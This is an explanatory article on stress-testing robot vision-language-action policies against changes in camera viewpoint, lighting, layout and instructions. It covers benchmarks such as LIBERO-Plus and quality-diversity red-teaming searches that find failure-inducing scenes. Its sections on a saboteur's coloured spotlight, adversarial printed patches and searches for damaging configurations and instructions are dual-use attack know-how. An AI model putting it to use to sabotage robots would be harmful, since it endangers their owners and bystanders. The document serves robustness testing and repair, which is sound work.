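# Testing robot policies against physical changes: viewpoint, light and printed patches

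## What is tested, and how it differs from adding noise to images

Robustness testing measures how often a robot's control program, called a policy, fails when the physical conditions around it change, such as when someone moves the camera, the afternoon sun comes in, a mug's handle faces the other way, or a leaflet lies on the table. The policy turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into the robot's movements. Most policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task dozens of times, and training adjusts the policy until it produces similar movements from the same images.

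The developer then measures how often the policy completes the task, normally in a scene very like the recorded one, known as the policy's nominal conditions. Even an excellent success rate there can be a poor guide to how the policy will perform in another room. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a policy named π0 on simulated tabletop tasks. It completed 94.2% of its attempts in nominal conditions and 15.8% after they changed the camera's viewpoint.

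### What goes in and what comes out

Most of the policies in these tests are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which is a language model trained on pictures as well as text, and training it further on robot recordings. OpenVLA is a much-tested example with public weights, which Kim, Pertsch and colleagues trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes (*OpenVLA*, 2024). At each step it takes one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and returns seven numbers. Three give the change in the gripper's position along the x, y and z axes, three give its rotation about those axes, and the last opens or closes the gripper.

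OpenVLA uses a language model to produce these numbers, so it treats them like words. Its developers divided the range of each number into 256 equal bins, excluding the lowest and highest 1% of training values, and the model picks a bin the way it would pick the next word. It produces about six actions a second on a consumer graphics card. In π0, according to *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026), a separate part of the network instead refines random noise into a short sequence of continuous movements, called a chunk.

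The two designs look alike from the outside, and many tests rely on that. A black-box test uses only the policy's outputs, not its weights or gradients (the derivatives that show how changing each pixel would change the action), so the same test runs on any policy. Cameras differ from robot to robot. A scene camera is fixed in the room, while a wrist camera sits on the arm near the gripper and moves with it. Some policies use one, and some use both.

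### Rollouts and failure rates

A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the start until success or the time limit. The failure rate is the share of rollouts that do not complete the task, or one minus the success rate. It depends on what somebody has decided counts as completing the task and how long the time limit is.

Simulated tests usually use tasks from *LIBERO*, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) originally built to study how robots learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. It has 130 tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations by people steering the simulated arm. Robustness tests mostly use 40 of them, in four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the robot must pick between two identical bowls based on their locations. The Object suite has a different object to fetch in every task, and the Goal suite keeps the same objects and layout but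 changes what the robot should do with them. The Long suite, which some papers call LIBERO-10, has longer tasks. Each task's goal is a list of conditions, such as the bowl being on the plate or the drawer being open, and the simulation stops as soon as all of them are met.

Such a check ignores how the robot got there. If the arm knocks over a bottle that isn't part of the goal and then puts the bowl on the plate, the rollout counts as a success. The time limit, by contrast, can be too strict. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a framework that searches for damaging physical conditions, sets it at the largest number of steps in each suite's training data. A policy that hesitates under strange light and would have finished a few seconds late therefore counts as a failure. A common protocol is 50 attempts at each of the ten tasks, or 500 rollouts per suite.

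### Why a robot is not an image classifier

An image classifier's error on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph, but a robot policy works in a closed loop, where each action changes the next image it receives. If the policy misjudges a mug's position by a centimetre as the arm reaches for it, the gripper ends up somewhere the human demonstrators never put it. The next image is then unlike anything in the training data, so the next action is more likely to be wrong as well.

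*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε per step in the situations the demonstrator met can make as many as T²ε mistakes in expectation over a task of T steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 200 steps, the worst case is 40 expected mistakes per attempt, compared with 0.2 if the errors were independent.

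Mistakes do less harm in many tasks because the robot can recover. If the gripper stops short of the handle, the next image shows the gap, and a policy whose training data include such images may close it. Let ε now be the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into, and suppose that an expert who took over after any single mistake could finish at an extra cost of at most u. Ross and colleagues show that the total extra cost is then at most uTε, which grows in proportion to the length of the task. If a mistake adds three bad steps, this limit is 0.6 in the example above. Moving a lamp can raise ε from the first image, and it can also lead the arm into positions from which the training data show no way to recover.

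How often a policy takes in a new image is partly a setting. Many policies carry out much of each chunk of actions before taking in another image, for as long as half a second to a second. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this on four simulated and two real tasks. It found that acting for long stretches without new images mainly helps policies that receive only the last frame or two, because human demonstrators act partly on memory, which so few frames cannot convey. Among policies given a long enough history of frames, those that re-planned most often did best. Robustness tests should therefore record this setting and keep it the same in nominal and changed conditions. It limits how soon the robot can correct an error, so if it changes along with the lighting, the test cannot separate the two effects.

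### A lamp beside a mug

Adding noise to a policy's images is the easiest way to disturb it, but the result does not measure robustness in general. A physical variation changes the scene, the light or the camera before the image forms. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) makes the same distinction for training data, between randomising the simulator's rendering and altering an existing image.

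A noise test adds a small random number to every pixel of every frame. The edges of a mug on a table, for example, stay where they were. The numbers are unrelated across cameras and frames, so an error at one step tends to offset an error at another. Only the tester's choice limits the noise. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and someone with access to the model's gradients could choose each one separately to do the most harm.

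Moving a desk lamp next to the mug changes the image without editing pixels directly. The mug casts a shadow across the table, a highlight appears on the glaze, and the white china turns yellowish, all at once. As the arm approaches, its shadow moves over the handle. Both cameras record the same light from different angles. The light stays there for the whole rollout, so if it makes the mug appear a centimetre too far to the left, it will probably do so at step after step. But the lamp cannot brighten one pixel without affecting its neighbour, and it cannot directly light the far side of the mug. Half a dozen numbers, such as its height, colour, intensity and beam width, describe it well enough for a test.

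The difference shows up in results. Fei and colleagues ran ten policies with one factor changed at a time, and their factors include both kinds of change. Under "noise" they blurred or fogged the finished image, or distorted it as textured glass would. For "light" they altered the colour, direction, highlights and shadows of the lighting in the simulated scene, and for "camera" they changed the distance, position and angle of the scene camera. Turned into failure rates, four of their ten policies look like this:

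| Policy | Nominal | Noise | Light | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (a faster successor to OpenVLA) | 2.9% | 23.3% | 14.2% | 40.3% |
| π0 | 5.8% | 20.6% | 20.4% | 84.2% |
| π0-fast (π0 with actions as tokens) | 14.5% | 24.2% | 27.0% | 33.6% |
| UniVLA (partly trained on video without action labels) | 4.8% | 74.7% | 40.9% | 95.7% |

The first three policies perform almost equally well under noise. A buyer who ranked them by that column would choose π0, which fails more than twice as often as either of the others when the camera moves. Performance under noise is a better guide to performance under changed light. Across all ten policies, those that cope with one mostly cope with the other, plausibly because both change how things look but not where they appear in the image. Even so, UniVLA fails nearly twice as often under noise as under changed light.

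### Four questions that get mixed up

A configuration is one setting of all the physical parameters under test, for example one lamp height, colour and intensity. Write θ for a configuration and F(θ) for the policy's failure rate in it. People who ask how robust a policy is may then mean any of these:

- How often does it fail in nominal conditions? This is F(θ₀), where θ₀ is the unchanged scene.
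- How often does it fail under one fixed change that the tester chose beforehand? This is F(θ₁) for a known θ₁. Fixed test suites repeat the question for a long list of changes.
- How often does it fail when configurations come at random from an allowed range? This is the average of F(θ) over the range, the random baseline.
- How often does it fail in the worst configuration within the range? This is the maximum of F(θ). A worst-case search looks for it with an optimiser that tries configuration after configuration. The search can only return the worst case it found, so the true maximum may be higher.

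In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) added a simulated spotlight to LIBERO scenes and tested SmolVLA, a small open VLA. On the Spatial suite, SmolVLA failed in 18.8% of rollouts without the spotlight, in 84.6% with random spotlight settings, and in 100% with the single setting that their search found, which they held fixed for all 500 rollouts.

All three figures are easy to misuse. The 84.6% depends as much on the range of light allowed as on the policy. Watanabe and colleagues allowed light of any hue, up to fully saturated, which few kitchens have. If they had drawn only from the whites and warm yellows of household bulbs, the average would presumably have been lower. The nominal figure, 18.8%, is already the failure rate under a small change, because they switched on shadows and reflections in all evaluations, including those without the spotlight. Standard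 LIBERO leaves these off, and the policy had trained without them.

Whether the worst case matters depends on how it could come about. For accidental changes, the relevant range is the robot's operating conditions, meaning those in which its owner intends to use it, and a bad configuration matters more the more often it occurs there. For deliberate interference, a configuration matters if somebody could set it up, however rarely it occurs by chance. Watanabe and colleagues assume an attacker who can place and adjust a lamp but knows nothing of the model's internals and cannot touch the lamp once the test has begun. A coloured spotlight aimed at the workspace is unlikely to occur by accident, but a saboteur could set one up cheaply. The same distinction applies to printed images, since an ordinary magazine page may end up on the table by chance, while an image computed to mislead the policy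 is unlikely to. The two concerns overlap, however. Watanabe and colleagues argue that the underlying weakness is often poor generalisation, which takes no advanced knowledge to exploit, and a search that finds a damaging lamp configuration is also useful to an engineer who isn't worried about attackers.

### A short history

The methods go back to three works from 2017, all about recognising or locating objects and none about VLAs. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector only on simulated images with random textures, lights, camera positions and clutter, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Leaving image noise out of the training barely changed the error (1.4 cm instead of 1.3), but leaving out the camera changes raised it to 2.0 cm, and a detector trained without clutter was off by 7.2 cm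 when clutter was present. Adversarial images with small, calculated pixel changes can fool a classifier, but they tend to stop working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, which appeared at a conference in 2018, by optimising over many views and lights at once. They 3D-printed a turtle that was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used a conspicuous printed sticker instead of small changes. Placed next to a banana, it changed a classifier's output from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. Optimising over many views is now common practice for making such patches, but *AdvScene* (2026) points out that this doesn't solve the problem of evaluation, because a patch is fixed once printed and its effect still depends on the camera's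 path, the distance and whatever else is in view.

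## Choosing which conditions to vary, and running fixed test suites

A tester starts from the robot's operating conditions and has to turn them into numbers to set in a simulator or on a bench. For example, a robot that clears mugs from a café counter might have its camera on a clamp that the cleaners sometimes knock. The blinds go up and down during the day, and customers leave mugs wherever they like. The tester can express the camera's movement as a rotation in degrees and a shift in centimetres, the light as a range of illuminance at the counter in lux, and the mugs' placement as an area of the counter measured in centimetres and a handle angle between 0 and 360 degrees. It is best to measure the limits. A few weeks of images from the robot's camera will show how far the clamp drifts, and a light meter will give the extremes of the light.

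### Factors, ranges and levels

Published suites are useful for choosing which conditions to vary, but they are a poor guide to how far to vary them because their ranges differ so much. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei and colleagues moved the scene camera 15 to 75 degrees around the scene and up to twice as far away, and turned it in place by 2 to 10 degrees. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept camera changes within 15 degrees and 5 cm. In *LIBERO-RIG*, a benchmark that alters only the robot's hardware and set-up, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved the camera along an arc of 5 to 50 degrees, and they say that even their mildest levels do not represent measured drift. A result for "camera changes" can therefore refer to anything from a slightly bumped camera to one mounted on a different wall.

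Light is harder to compare because the simulated lamps in these suites have no lux value. Chen and colleagues raised or lowered intensity by a fraction of its original value. A tester who has measured lux in a real room needs to match the simulated images to real ones before comparing results, for example by placing a grey card in both scenes.

It is hard to guess in advance which factors matter, so the first pass should be broad. Cui and colleagues varied eleven factors, including the height of the table, the position of the robot's base and the bracket of the wrist camera. At the middle of their five levels, average success across eight policies ranged from 45%, with the scene camera in a new place, to 93%, with noise on the arm's reported position. Average success was also 93% with no change.

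Testing each factor at several levels shows where a policy begins to fail. Averaged over all factors, the eight policies completed 93.2% of rollouts in nominal conditions and 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at the five levels. A test at a single level could have shown anything from almost no loss to a near halving, depending on the level chosen. Testing several levels also gives engineers a usable tolerance. π0.5, the successor to π0, stayed above 80% success when the scene camera was turned in place by up to 15 degrees, but only up to 10 degrees when the camera moved around the workspace. If only a few levels can be tested, they should start small and be closest together near the expected limit of the operating conditions.

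### One change at a time, or several

Changing one factor at a time shows what caused a failure and requires few configurations. Six parameters at five levels each make 30 configurations. Testing every pair of parameters takes 375, and the full grid takes 15,625, or about 7.8 million rollouts at 500 per configuration. For comparison, all of LIBERO-RIG took 881,500 rollouts for nine policies.

The drawback is that real changes arrive together and may do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. Fei and colleagues tested this with OpenVLA-OFT, using 2,000 trials for each of six changes and for each pair. Write s₀₀ for the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates with one of them, and s₁₁ for the rate with both. If the two changes did their damage independently, the share of successes that survives both would be the product of the shares that survive each:

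s₁₁/s₀₀ = (s₁₀/s₀₀) × (s₀₁/s₀₀)

Their measure is the covariance of the two changes among successful rollouts, which equals (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁)/S², where S is the sum of the four success rates. It is negative exactly when the two changes together preserve a smaller share of successes than the product of the shares each preserves alone. They found it consistently negative. If a shifted camera preserves 60% of successes and dim light preserves 90%, a tester should expect the two together to preserve less than 54%.

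A sensible compromise is to test every factor alone, then pairs of the most damaging factors, then random combinations drawn from the operating conditions. Only the random combinations estimate the random baseline. Averaging the single-factor results does not estimate it, because that average leaves out combinations and weights rare and common factors equally.

### Checking that the task can still be done

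A failure counts against the policy only in a feasible configuration, meaning one in which a competent policy on the same robot could succeed. A configuration is infeasible if the arm cannot do the task, for instance because the bowl is out of reach, or if the cameras no longer show what the policy needs to see.

The most direct check is to have a person teleoperate the robot through the task. Success shows that the arm can do the task. It also shows that the images the policy receives are sufficient, provided the operator sees only those images and not the table itself. In simulation, a motion planner can replace the person. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) generated its training demonstrations with planners that have access to the simulator's full state. Running such a planner again in the changed scene is an easy way to test reach and grasp, but it doesn't test visibility,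 because the planner gets every object's position from the simulator and can succeed even if the camera shows none of the objects.

Cui and colleagues tested visibility separately by replaying a human demonstration under each changed camera and checking frame by frame whether the objects named in the goal stayed in the picture. In 5% of the camera rollouts, a goal object never appeared. The check also explained some suspicious results. For example, OpenVLA-OFT fell to 23% on the Goal suite with the camera 35 degrees away, but no rollout in that condition had a hidden goal object, so the drop was due to the policy.

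For changes to the robot's base, Cui and colleagues used a scripted controller that followed the demonstrated path while constantly re-reading the arm's true position. It succeeded in 26 of 40 combinations of the change's size and direction, but the policies under test solved 13 of the other 14. Success by any person, planner or policy proves that a configuration is feasible, but a failure is only weak evidence that it is infeasible. The team had learned this earlier, when they replayed recorded commands without correction and the results suggested that even mild changes to the control rate made the tasks unsolvable. An unsolved configuration deserves a closer look before the tester drops it or lets a program repair it.

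The test software needs a check too. With every parameter at its nominal value, it should reproduce the nominal success rate. Cui and colleagues required an exact match with a set of archived results before each run.

### LIBERO-Plus, factor by factor

Most later papers report results on Fei and colleagues' suite. It has 10,030 variants of the 40 LIBERO tasks, each with one factor changed, and a policy gets one attempt at each variant. The table averages the results of the ten policies in an analysis that preceded the final suite but used the same seven factors.

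| Factor | What changes | Mean success | Worst and best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nominal conditions | 90.6% | 76.5–97.6% |
| Camera | distance, position and angle of the scene camera | 28.5% | 0.3–66.4% |
| Robot start | the arm's initial joint angles | 30.5% | 4.1–50.3% |
| Image noise | blur, fog, glass-like distortion | 50.8% | 12.2–79.4% |
| Layout | added objects, or the target moved or turned | 60.9% | 31.6–77.1% |
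| Light | colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 61.0% | 4.4–91.6% |
| Instruction | rewording | 65.3% | 26.8–83.6% |
| Background | textures of walls and work surface | 67.5% | 14.5–92.5% |

The best-known result is that success rates fell from over 90% to below 30% under camera changes. The size of the drop depends heavily on whether the policy has a wrist camera, which the suite leaves in its usual place. OpenVLA-OFT completed 59.7% of the camera variants, while a version trained without the wrist camera completed 16.8%.

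The "camera" category also combines changes that differ in difficulty. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained on one view succeeded in 1.1% of variants that changed the camera's distance, 13.2% of those that changed its position and 45.7% of those that only turned it. Omitting the distance variants would make the same policy look considerably better.

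Fei and colleagues set the suite's five difficulty levels by running four policies on every variant and counting how many succeeded, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5. A level-5 variant therefore need not have a larger camera movement than a level-2 variant. The levels also don't show whether a level-5 variant can be solved at all, but later work found that most of the camera variants can. In *HOMEWARD*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) convert images from a moved camera back into the training view before the policy sees them, without retraining anything. With this correction, π0.5 solved 92.6% of the 487 level-5 camera variants.

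Lyu and colleagues also found a problem with the best-known single figure, π0's low score under camera changes. The released LIBERO-Plus software adds text from the variant's file name to the instruction. On the camera variants, π0 scores 14.8% with that text and 68.0% with the ordinary instruction, so the added text probably caused most of the reported drop. π0 was one of the four grading policies, so by definition it had failed every level-5 variant, yet it solved 48.3% of the level-5 camera variants when given the ordinary instruction. Camera changes still lower success after this correction. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, OpenVLA-OFT solved only 62.5% of the camera variants, and OpenVLA 3.6%.

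### Memorised positions

Zhou, Xu and colleagues argue in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that high nominal scores on LIBERO partly reflect memorised positions, since its test scenes put the objects almost where the demonstrations had them. Fei and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Five of their ten policies did nearly as well with extra objects on the table, but success dropped sharply when the target was in a different place.

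They also changed the robot's instructions. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object suite hardly changed. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the policies kept fetching the original one. For example, when asked for the butter, the robot picked up the alphabet soup. A small drop in success under reworded instructions is therefore poor evidence that a policy understands them, and a test should include at least one condition in which the original movement no longer completes the task.

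### LIBERO-MOR, Colosseum V2 and the 17-perturbation study

Chen and colleagues test more of the control loop in LIBERO-MOR. They apply 22 changes, each at three levels, to the images, the instruction, the arm's reported state, the commands sent to the motors and the scene. Each of seven VLAs made 13,200 attempts with these changes and 200 without them. Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without the changes, and average success rates ranged from 39.7% to 62.7% with them. Covering part of the image reduced success the most, to an average of a third of each policy's rate without changes.

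Something common to most of the perturbed runs, and absent from the clean ones, may account for part of the gap between their success rates. π0.5 completed 97% of clean rollouts but lost at least 21 points at the mildest level of each of the 22 changes, including JPEG compression at quality 90, which is barely visible. Its success rate also rose with more added objects, from 75.5% with one to 93% with five. Differences between levels are safer to use than the gap from clean runs. π0.5 succeeded in 68.5% of rollouts with the scene camera shifted by up to 5 degrees and 1 cm, and in 31.5% at 15 degrees and 5 cm.

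In Colosseum V2, Morgan and colleagues used the ManiSkill simulator instead of LIBERO, with 28 tasks for one or two arms. The benchmark has 19 perturbations: eleven visual, four to the instruction, three to the size or starting position of objects, and one that combines all the others. The combined condition is a useful stress test, but a failure in it cannot be traced to a particular perturbation. The researchers trained π0.5 and ACT, a much smaller policy without pretraining, on 100 demonstrations per task and ran 200 rollouts for each combination of task and perturbation.

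Visual changes reduced ACT's success by about 29% on average in both one-arm and two-arm tasks, and π0.5's by 8% and 10% respectively. But π0.5 also succeeded less often in nominal conditions, completing 21.2% of one-arm and 12.6% of two-arm rollouts, against 29.2% and 44.5% for ACT. A policy that rarely succeeds has little room to get worse, so Morgan and colleagues excluded tasks with less than 10% nominal success from these averages. A buyer should still look at both nominal success and the reduction. Some changes improved success, such as using a larger banana, which is easier to scoop.

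*On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) compared 17 perturbations of actions, instructions, scenes and observations. It found that policies were most fragile to perturbed actions, and that policies built to withstand visual changes were no more robust to other kinds of perturbation. Cui and colleagues found much the same limit of visual training.

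The ranking of the inputs is less certain. In LIBERO-MOR, policies kept 60.8% of their clean success when the commands were disturbed and 55.4% when the images were, which is the opposite order. Both rankings can be right, because motor noise and blur have no common scale. The order depends largely on the range of disturbances chosen for each input.

Two suites can also report very different results for similar tests. Cui and colleagues added noise of up to 50 mm and 8 degrees to the hand position reported to the policy, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate barely fell. Chen and colleagues added up to 50 mm and 15 degrees, and its success rate fell to 11.5%. The larger rotation might explain some of the difference, but at Chen and colleagues' middle level, 30 mm and 10 degrees, the rate had already fallen to 24%. A difference in how the two teams feed the noise to the policy seems a likelier cause.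 Anyone comparing scores across suites should check the code as well as the ranges.

### Scores in late 2026

The 2025 figures for LIBERO-Plus describe older policies. By late 2026 the best camera scores were around 95%, mostly from systems trained on similar changes. Among the full-suite results below, the highest overall score for a policy without such training is 89.6%, from the *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026). *RoboSeed* (2026) and *Leap-VLA* (2026) also report results for policies trained only on ordinary LIBERO data, and *ZimaBlue* (2026) gives camera results for one model before and after training on the LIBERO-Plus training set. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on that same set to produce OpenVLA-OFT+.

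| Policy | Trained on similar changes? | Camera | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* | no | 84.8% | 98.4% |
| *Leap-VLA* | no | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| *RoboSeed* | no | 65.7% | 94.9% |
| *ZimaBlue*, before | no | 58.1% | – |
| *ZimaBlue*, after | yes | 95.4% | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT+ | yes | 92.8% | 94.9% |
| π0.5 with the view correction of Lyu and colleagues | no | 95.1% | – |

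*Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) reports 94.4% for camera changes and 94.1% for light changes. These results come from only 30 variants per suite, which leaves about 17 per factor, and the system was given a recorded demonstration.

Most of these policies now handle the lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus well. Under camera changes, policies trained on such changes still do better than those that were not. However, the benefit of this training is narrow. In *VLA-Retain* (2026), tuning OpenVLA-OFT on changed camera views raised its camera score from 55.2% to 94.5%, but its score with a changed starting arm position only went from 25.2% to 25.5%.

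### What a fixed list of conditions misses

The training and test camera angles in LIBERO-Plus differ by only 5 degrees, so a policy can reach 95% by handling views very close to ones it has seen. Lyu and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT+, which scored 95.7% on the LIBERO-Plus camera variants in their runs, on five other kinds of camera change and found differences that the fixed variants had not revealed. The policy scored 91.2% with random placements near the original position, 83.0% with a different lens, and 76.5% with a camera that drifted during the rollout. With the camera moved around the workspace, it scored 68.2% on the Long suite and 84.2% on the other suites.

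Even when only one factor varies, a fixed test suite can miss failures between its listed conditions. For example, a lamp may cast a highlight on a mug's handle only at angles between 12 and 15 degrees, so a policy that fails because of the highlight will still pass tests at 10 and 20 degrees. If a policy fails in 1% of the allowed range, thirty configurations chosen at random will all miss the failures with a probability of 0.99³⁰, or 74%. Running more rollouts at the same thirty settings won't reveal the failures they missed.

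Fixed suites can also miss failures particular to one policy. Leap-VLA does better than RoboSeed's policy when the camera moves but fails about nine times as often when the light changes. In LIBERO-MOR, motion blur left one policy with 2% of its clean success rate and another with 69%. A fixed suite reveals such a weakness only if it includes the right condition, and its designers choose conditions with existing policies in mind. To build LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues began with 14,000 candidate variants and removed those that all or most of their baseline policies could solve. If a newer policy fails on one of the removed variants, LIBERO-Plus will not show it.

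## Finding many different failures and training on them

A worst-case search can find failures that a fixed list misses, but it returns only one configuration, and training on that configuration alone may not repair the policy. Suppose the search finds that a magenta lamp to the left of the table makes the robot miss the bowl, and after more training under that lamp, the robot picks up the bowl again. The policy may have learned to locate bowls under coloured light, or it may only have learned to reach further right whenever the image is pink. Testing under the same lamp can't distinguish between the two. And if the policy also fails when the bowl is near the edge of the table, the search may have missed that failure because the lamp reduced performance more.

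Such a search can use CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), an optimiser that draws a batch of configurations from a bell-shaped distribution, tests them and moves the distribution towards the most damaging ones. Repeating a CMA-ES search doesn't reliably find different failures, because each run heads for the most damaging configurations and the results tend to be similar. Repairing the policy requires failures with different causes, so the search has to reward variety as well as damage.

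### Keeping the worst scene of each kind

Quality-diversity searches can find many different failures. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described a simple one called MAP-Elites, with robot design as one example. The user picks a few features, such as height and weight, and divides each into intervals to form a grid. Each cell holds the fastest robot found so far in that range of height and weight. The algorithm picks a robot from the grid at random, alters it slightly and measures the result. The new robot goes into the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a slower one. Because robots are compared only with others of similar height and weight, the grid can keep a slow robot of unusual height that an ordinary optimiser would drop early. A few alterations later, that robot may lead to a very fast one.

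In robustness testing, scenes take the place of designs, and the policy's failure rate takes the place of speed. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, built such a search for VLAs and named it Q-DEG. It describes each scene with 25 parameters, including the positions of the objects, and an optimiser related to CMA-ES proposes their values. Some proposed layouts no longer match the instruction. For example, the task may be to pick up the bowl next to the plate, but the new layout puts that bowl across the table. A repair program (a mixed-integer quadratic program) then adjusts the layout until the instruction fits again.

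The policy attempts each scene four times, so the measured failure rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Q-DEG places each scene in a grid of 100 by 100 cells, based on the policy's internal activations just before it outputs an action. In π0.5 these are 1,024 numbers. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduces them to the two coordinates that determine the cell. Two lamp settings that produce nearly the same activations therefore share a cell, even if their parameters are very different. This loses detail, because the two coordinates capture only about half of the variation in the activations.

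Each cell also has a threshold, which rises as the search finds damaging scenes there. The optimiser's reward for a scene is its failure rate minus the cell's threshold. A scene with a 75% failure rate in a cell whose threshold has reached 60% earns 0.15, while a scene with a 25% failure rate in a new cell with a threshold of zero earns 0.25. The search therefore moves on from a weakness it has already explored, even if that weakness is the most severe.

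Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with CMA-ES and with random scenes close to the default ones, using three policies on the LIBERO Spatial suite. Each method had 3,200 rollouts, with four attempts at each of 800 scenes. Q-DEG's scenes were more varied, as measured with a separate image-recognition network. CMA-ES found about as many usable scenes as Q-DEG for the two weaker policies, π0-fast and OpenVLA-OFT, but fewer for π0.5.

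A scene counts as usable here if the policy fails at least once and succeeds at least once in four attempts. A single chance failure is enough, which inflates the counts. π0.5 fails 1.6% of its attempts on the unchanged tasks. If those failures are spread evenly across the tasks, 800 unchanged scenes would yield about 50 usable ones.

### Scenes in which every attempt fails

Q-DEG gives a scene a score of zero if all four rollouts fail, the same score as a scene with no failures. A scene with no successes may be infeasible, and it supplies nothing to train on, because Q-DEG repairs a policy by having it imitate its own successful rollouts in the difficult scenes, without human demonstrations.

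The rule also discards the scenes that a safety engineer would most want to see. If the policy fails in a scene 90% of the time, it has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of failing four times in a row, so Q-DEG usually discards the scene. Q-DEG always discards a scene in which the policy always fails, even if another policy could handle it.

How much this matters depends on the range of scenes. Zhao and colleagues also sampled all 25 parameters uniformly over their full ranges. In 3,200 rollouts, this produced an average of 0 usable scenes for π0-fast, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5, mostly because the policies failed every attempt at the others. Scenes where a policy always fails may still be solvable. π0.5 succeeded at least once in each of its 179 usable scenes, which were 22% of the 800 it tried. If the ranges were the same for all three policies, at least a fifth of the scenes that π0-fast faced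 were solvable, though none were usable for it. Most of the level-5 camera variants in LIBERO-Plus also turned out to be solvable.

A tester can recover much of this information with little effort by keeping a separate list of scenes where every attempt failed, then running a second policy, a motion planner or a human operator on them. If any of these succeeds in a scene, the tester moves that scene to the list of real weaknesses.

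Such failures can also become training data. *VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pool of random scenes and ranks them by how far the policy's activations lie from those for its training data. It drops near-duplicates, which probably fail for the same reason, and runs the rest. A vision-language model then describes what went wrong in each failed rollout and assembles a corrected sequence from a library of skills, such as locating the object again or realigning the gripper. Inverse kinematics, which computes the joint angles for a desired gripper position, converts the sequence into movements. If the corrected attempt succeeds in simulation, it becomes a demonstration. Otherwise, the model revises the plan and tries again.

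Across four manipulation tasks, the policies failed in 92.33% of the selected scenes. Training on the corrected attempts raised overall success by 49.25% in simulation and 57.50% on real hardware. A successful correction shows that the arm can do the task in that scene, though visibility still needs a separate check.

### Testing a repaired policy on another search's scenes

Zhao and colleagues trained each policy separately on the successes from each search, for 10,000 steps. They held back 20% of each search's scenes for testing, then tested every trained policy on every held-back set. The table gives success rates for π0.5, with the training data across the top.

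| Test scenes | No extra training | Random, near default | Uniform, full range | CMA-ES | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default tasks | 98.4% | 85.6% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| Random, near default | 77.4% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| CMA-ES | 55.0% | 49.4% | 60.2% | 69.2% | 58.0% |
| Q-DEG | 38.0% | 61.8% | 71.7% | 70.5% | 81.8% |

The most impressive result, in the bottom row, came from training on Q-DEG's scenes, which raised success on other Q-DEG scenes from 38.0% to 81.8%. But the same policy improved by only three points on the CMA-ES scenes, to 58.0%. The policy trained on CMA-ES scenes reached 69.2% there, and the one trained on uniform samples also did slightly better than the Q-DEG policy.

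The random scenes near the default are the only difficult set here that neither search produced, so they allow the fairest comparison between the two. Q-DEG leads by 88.1% to 83.3%. The percentages in that row are all consistent with 168 attempts, or 42 scenes with four attempts each. If that is the size of the set, the lead is eight attempts, which could easily be chance.

The other two policies gave different results. OpenVLA-OFT rose from 45.8% to 75.8% on the CMA-ES scenes after training on Q-DEG scenes, but only to 48.3% after training on CMA-ES scenes. This is the best evidence in the study that a narrow set of failures makes poor training data. π0-fast hardly improved on Q-DEG's held-out scenes (54.8% to 56.1%) and fell from 96.8% to 89.6% on the default tasks.

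A repaired policy should therefore be tested on scenes from a different search than the one that supplied its training data, or at least on a random sample from the operating conditions. Holding back a fifth of the scenes prevents the policy from simply memorising the test, but those scenes still share the search's biases with the training scenes. The tester should also rerun the nominal tasks.

The choice of test set can reverse the decision about whether to train on Q-DEG's scenes. This training raised π0.5's failures on the default tasks from 8 to 22 in 500, so it reduces total failures only if the robot meets difficult scenes often enough. They must make up at least about 6% of attempts if they resemble Q-DEG's scenes, or about 48% if they resemble the CMA-ES scenes.

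The same problem appears when the search varies the wording of the instruction instead of the scene. *Red Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* uses Q-DIG, a quality-diversity search, to find instructions that make a policy fail. Training OpenVLA-OFT on these instructions raised its success rate from 63.9% to 88.9% on new Q-DIG instructions, but only from 66.2% to 66.9% on instructions from another generator, ERT. Training on ERT's instructions carried over better, raising the success rate on Q-DIG's to 76.4%.

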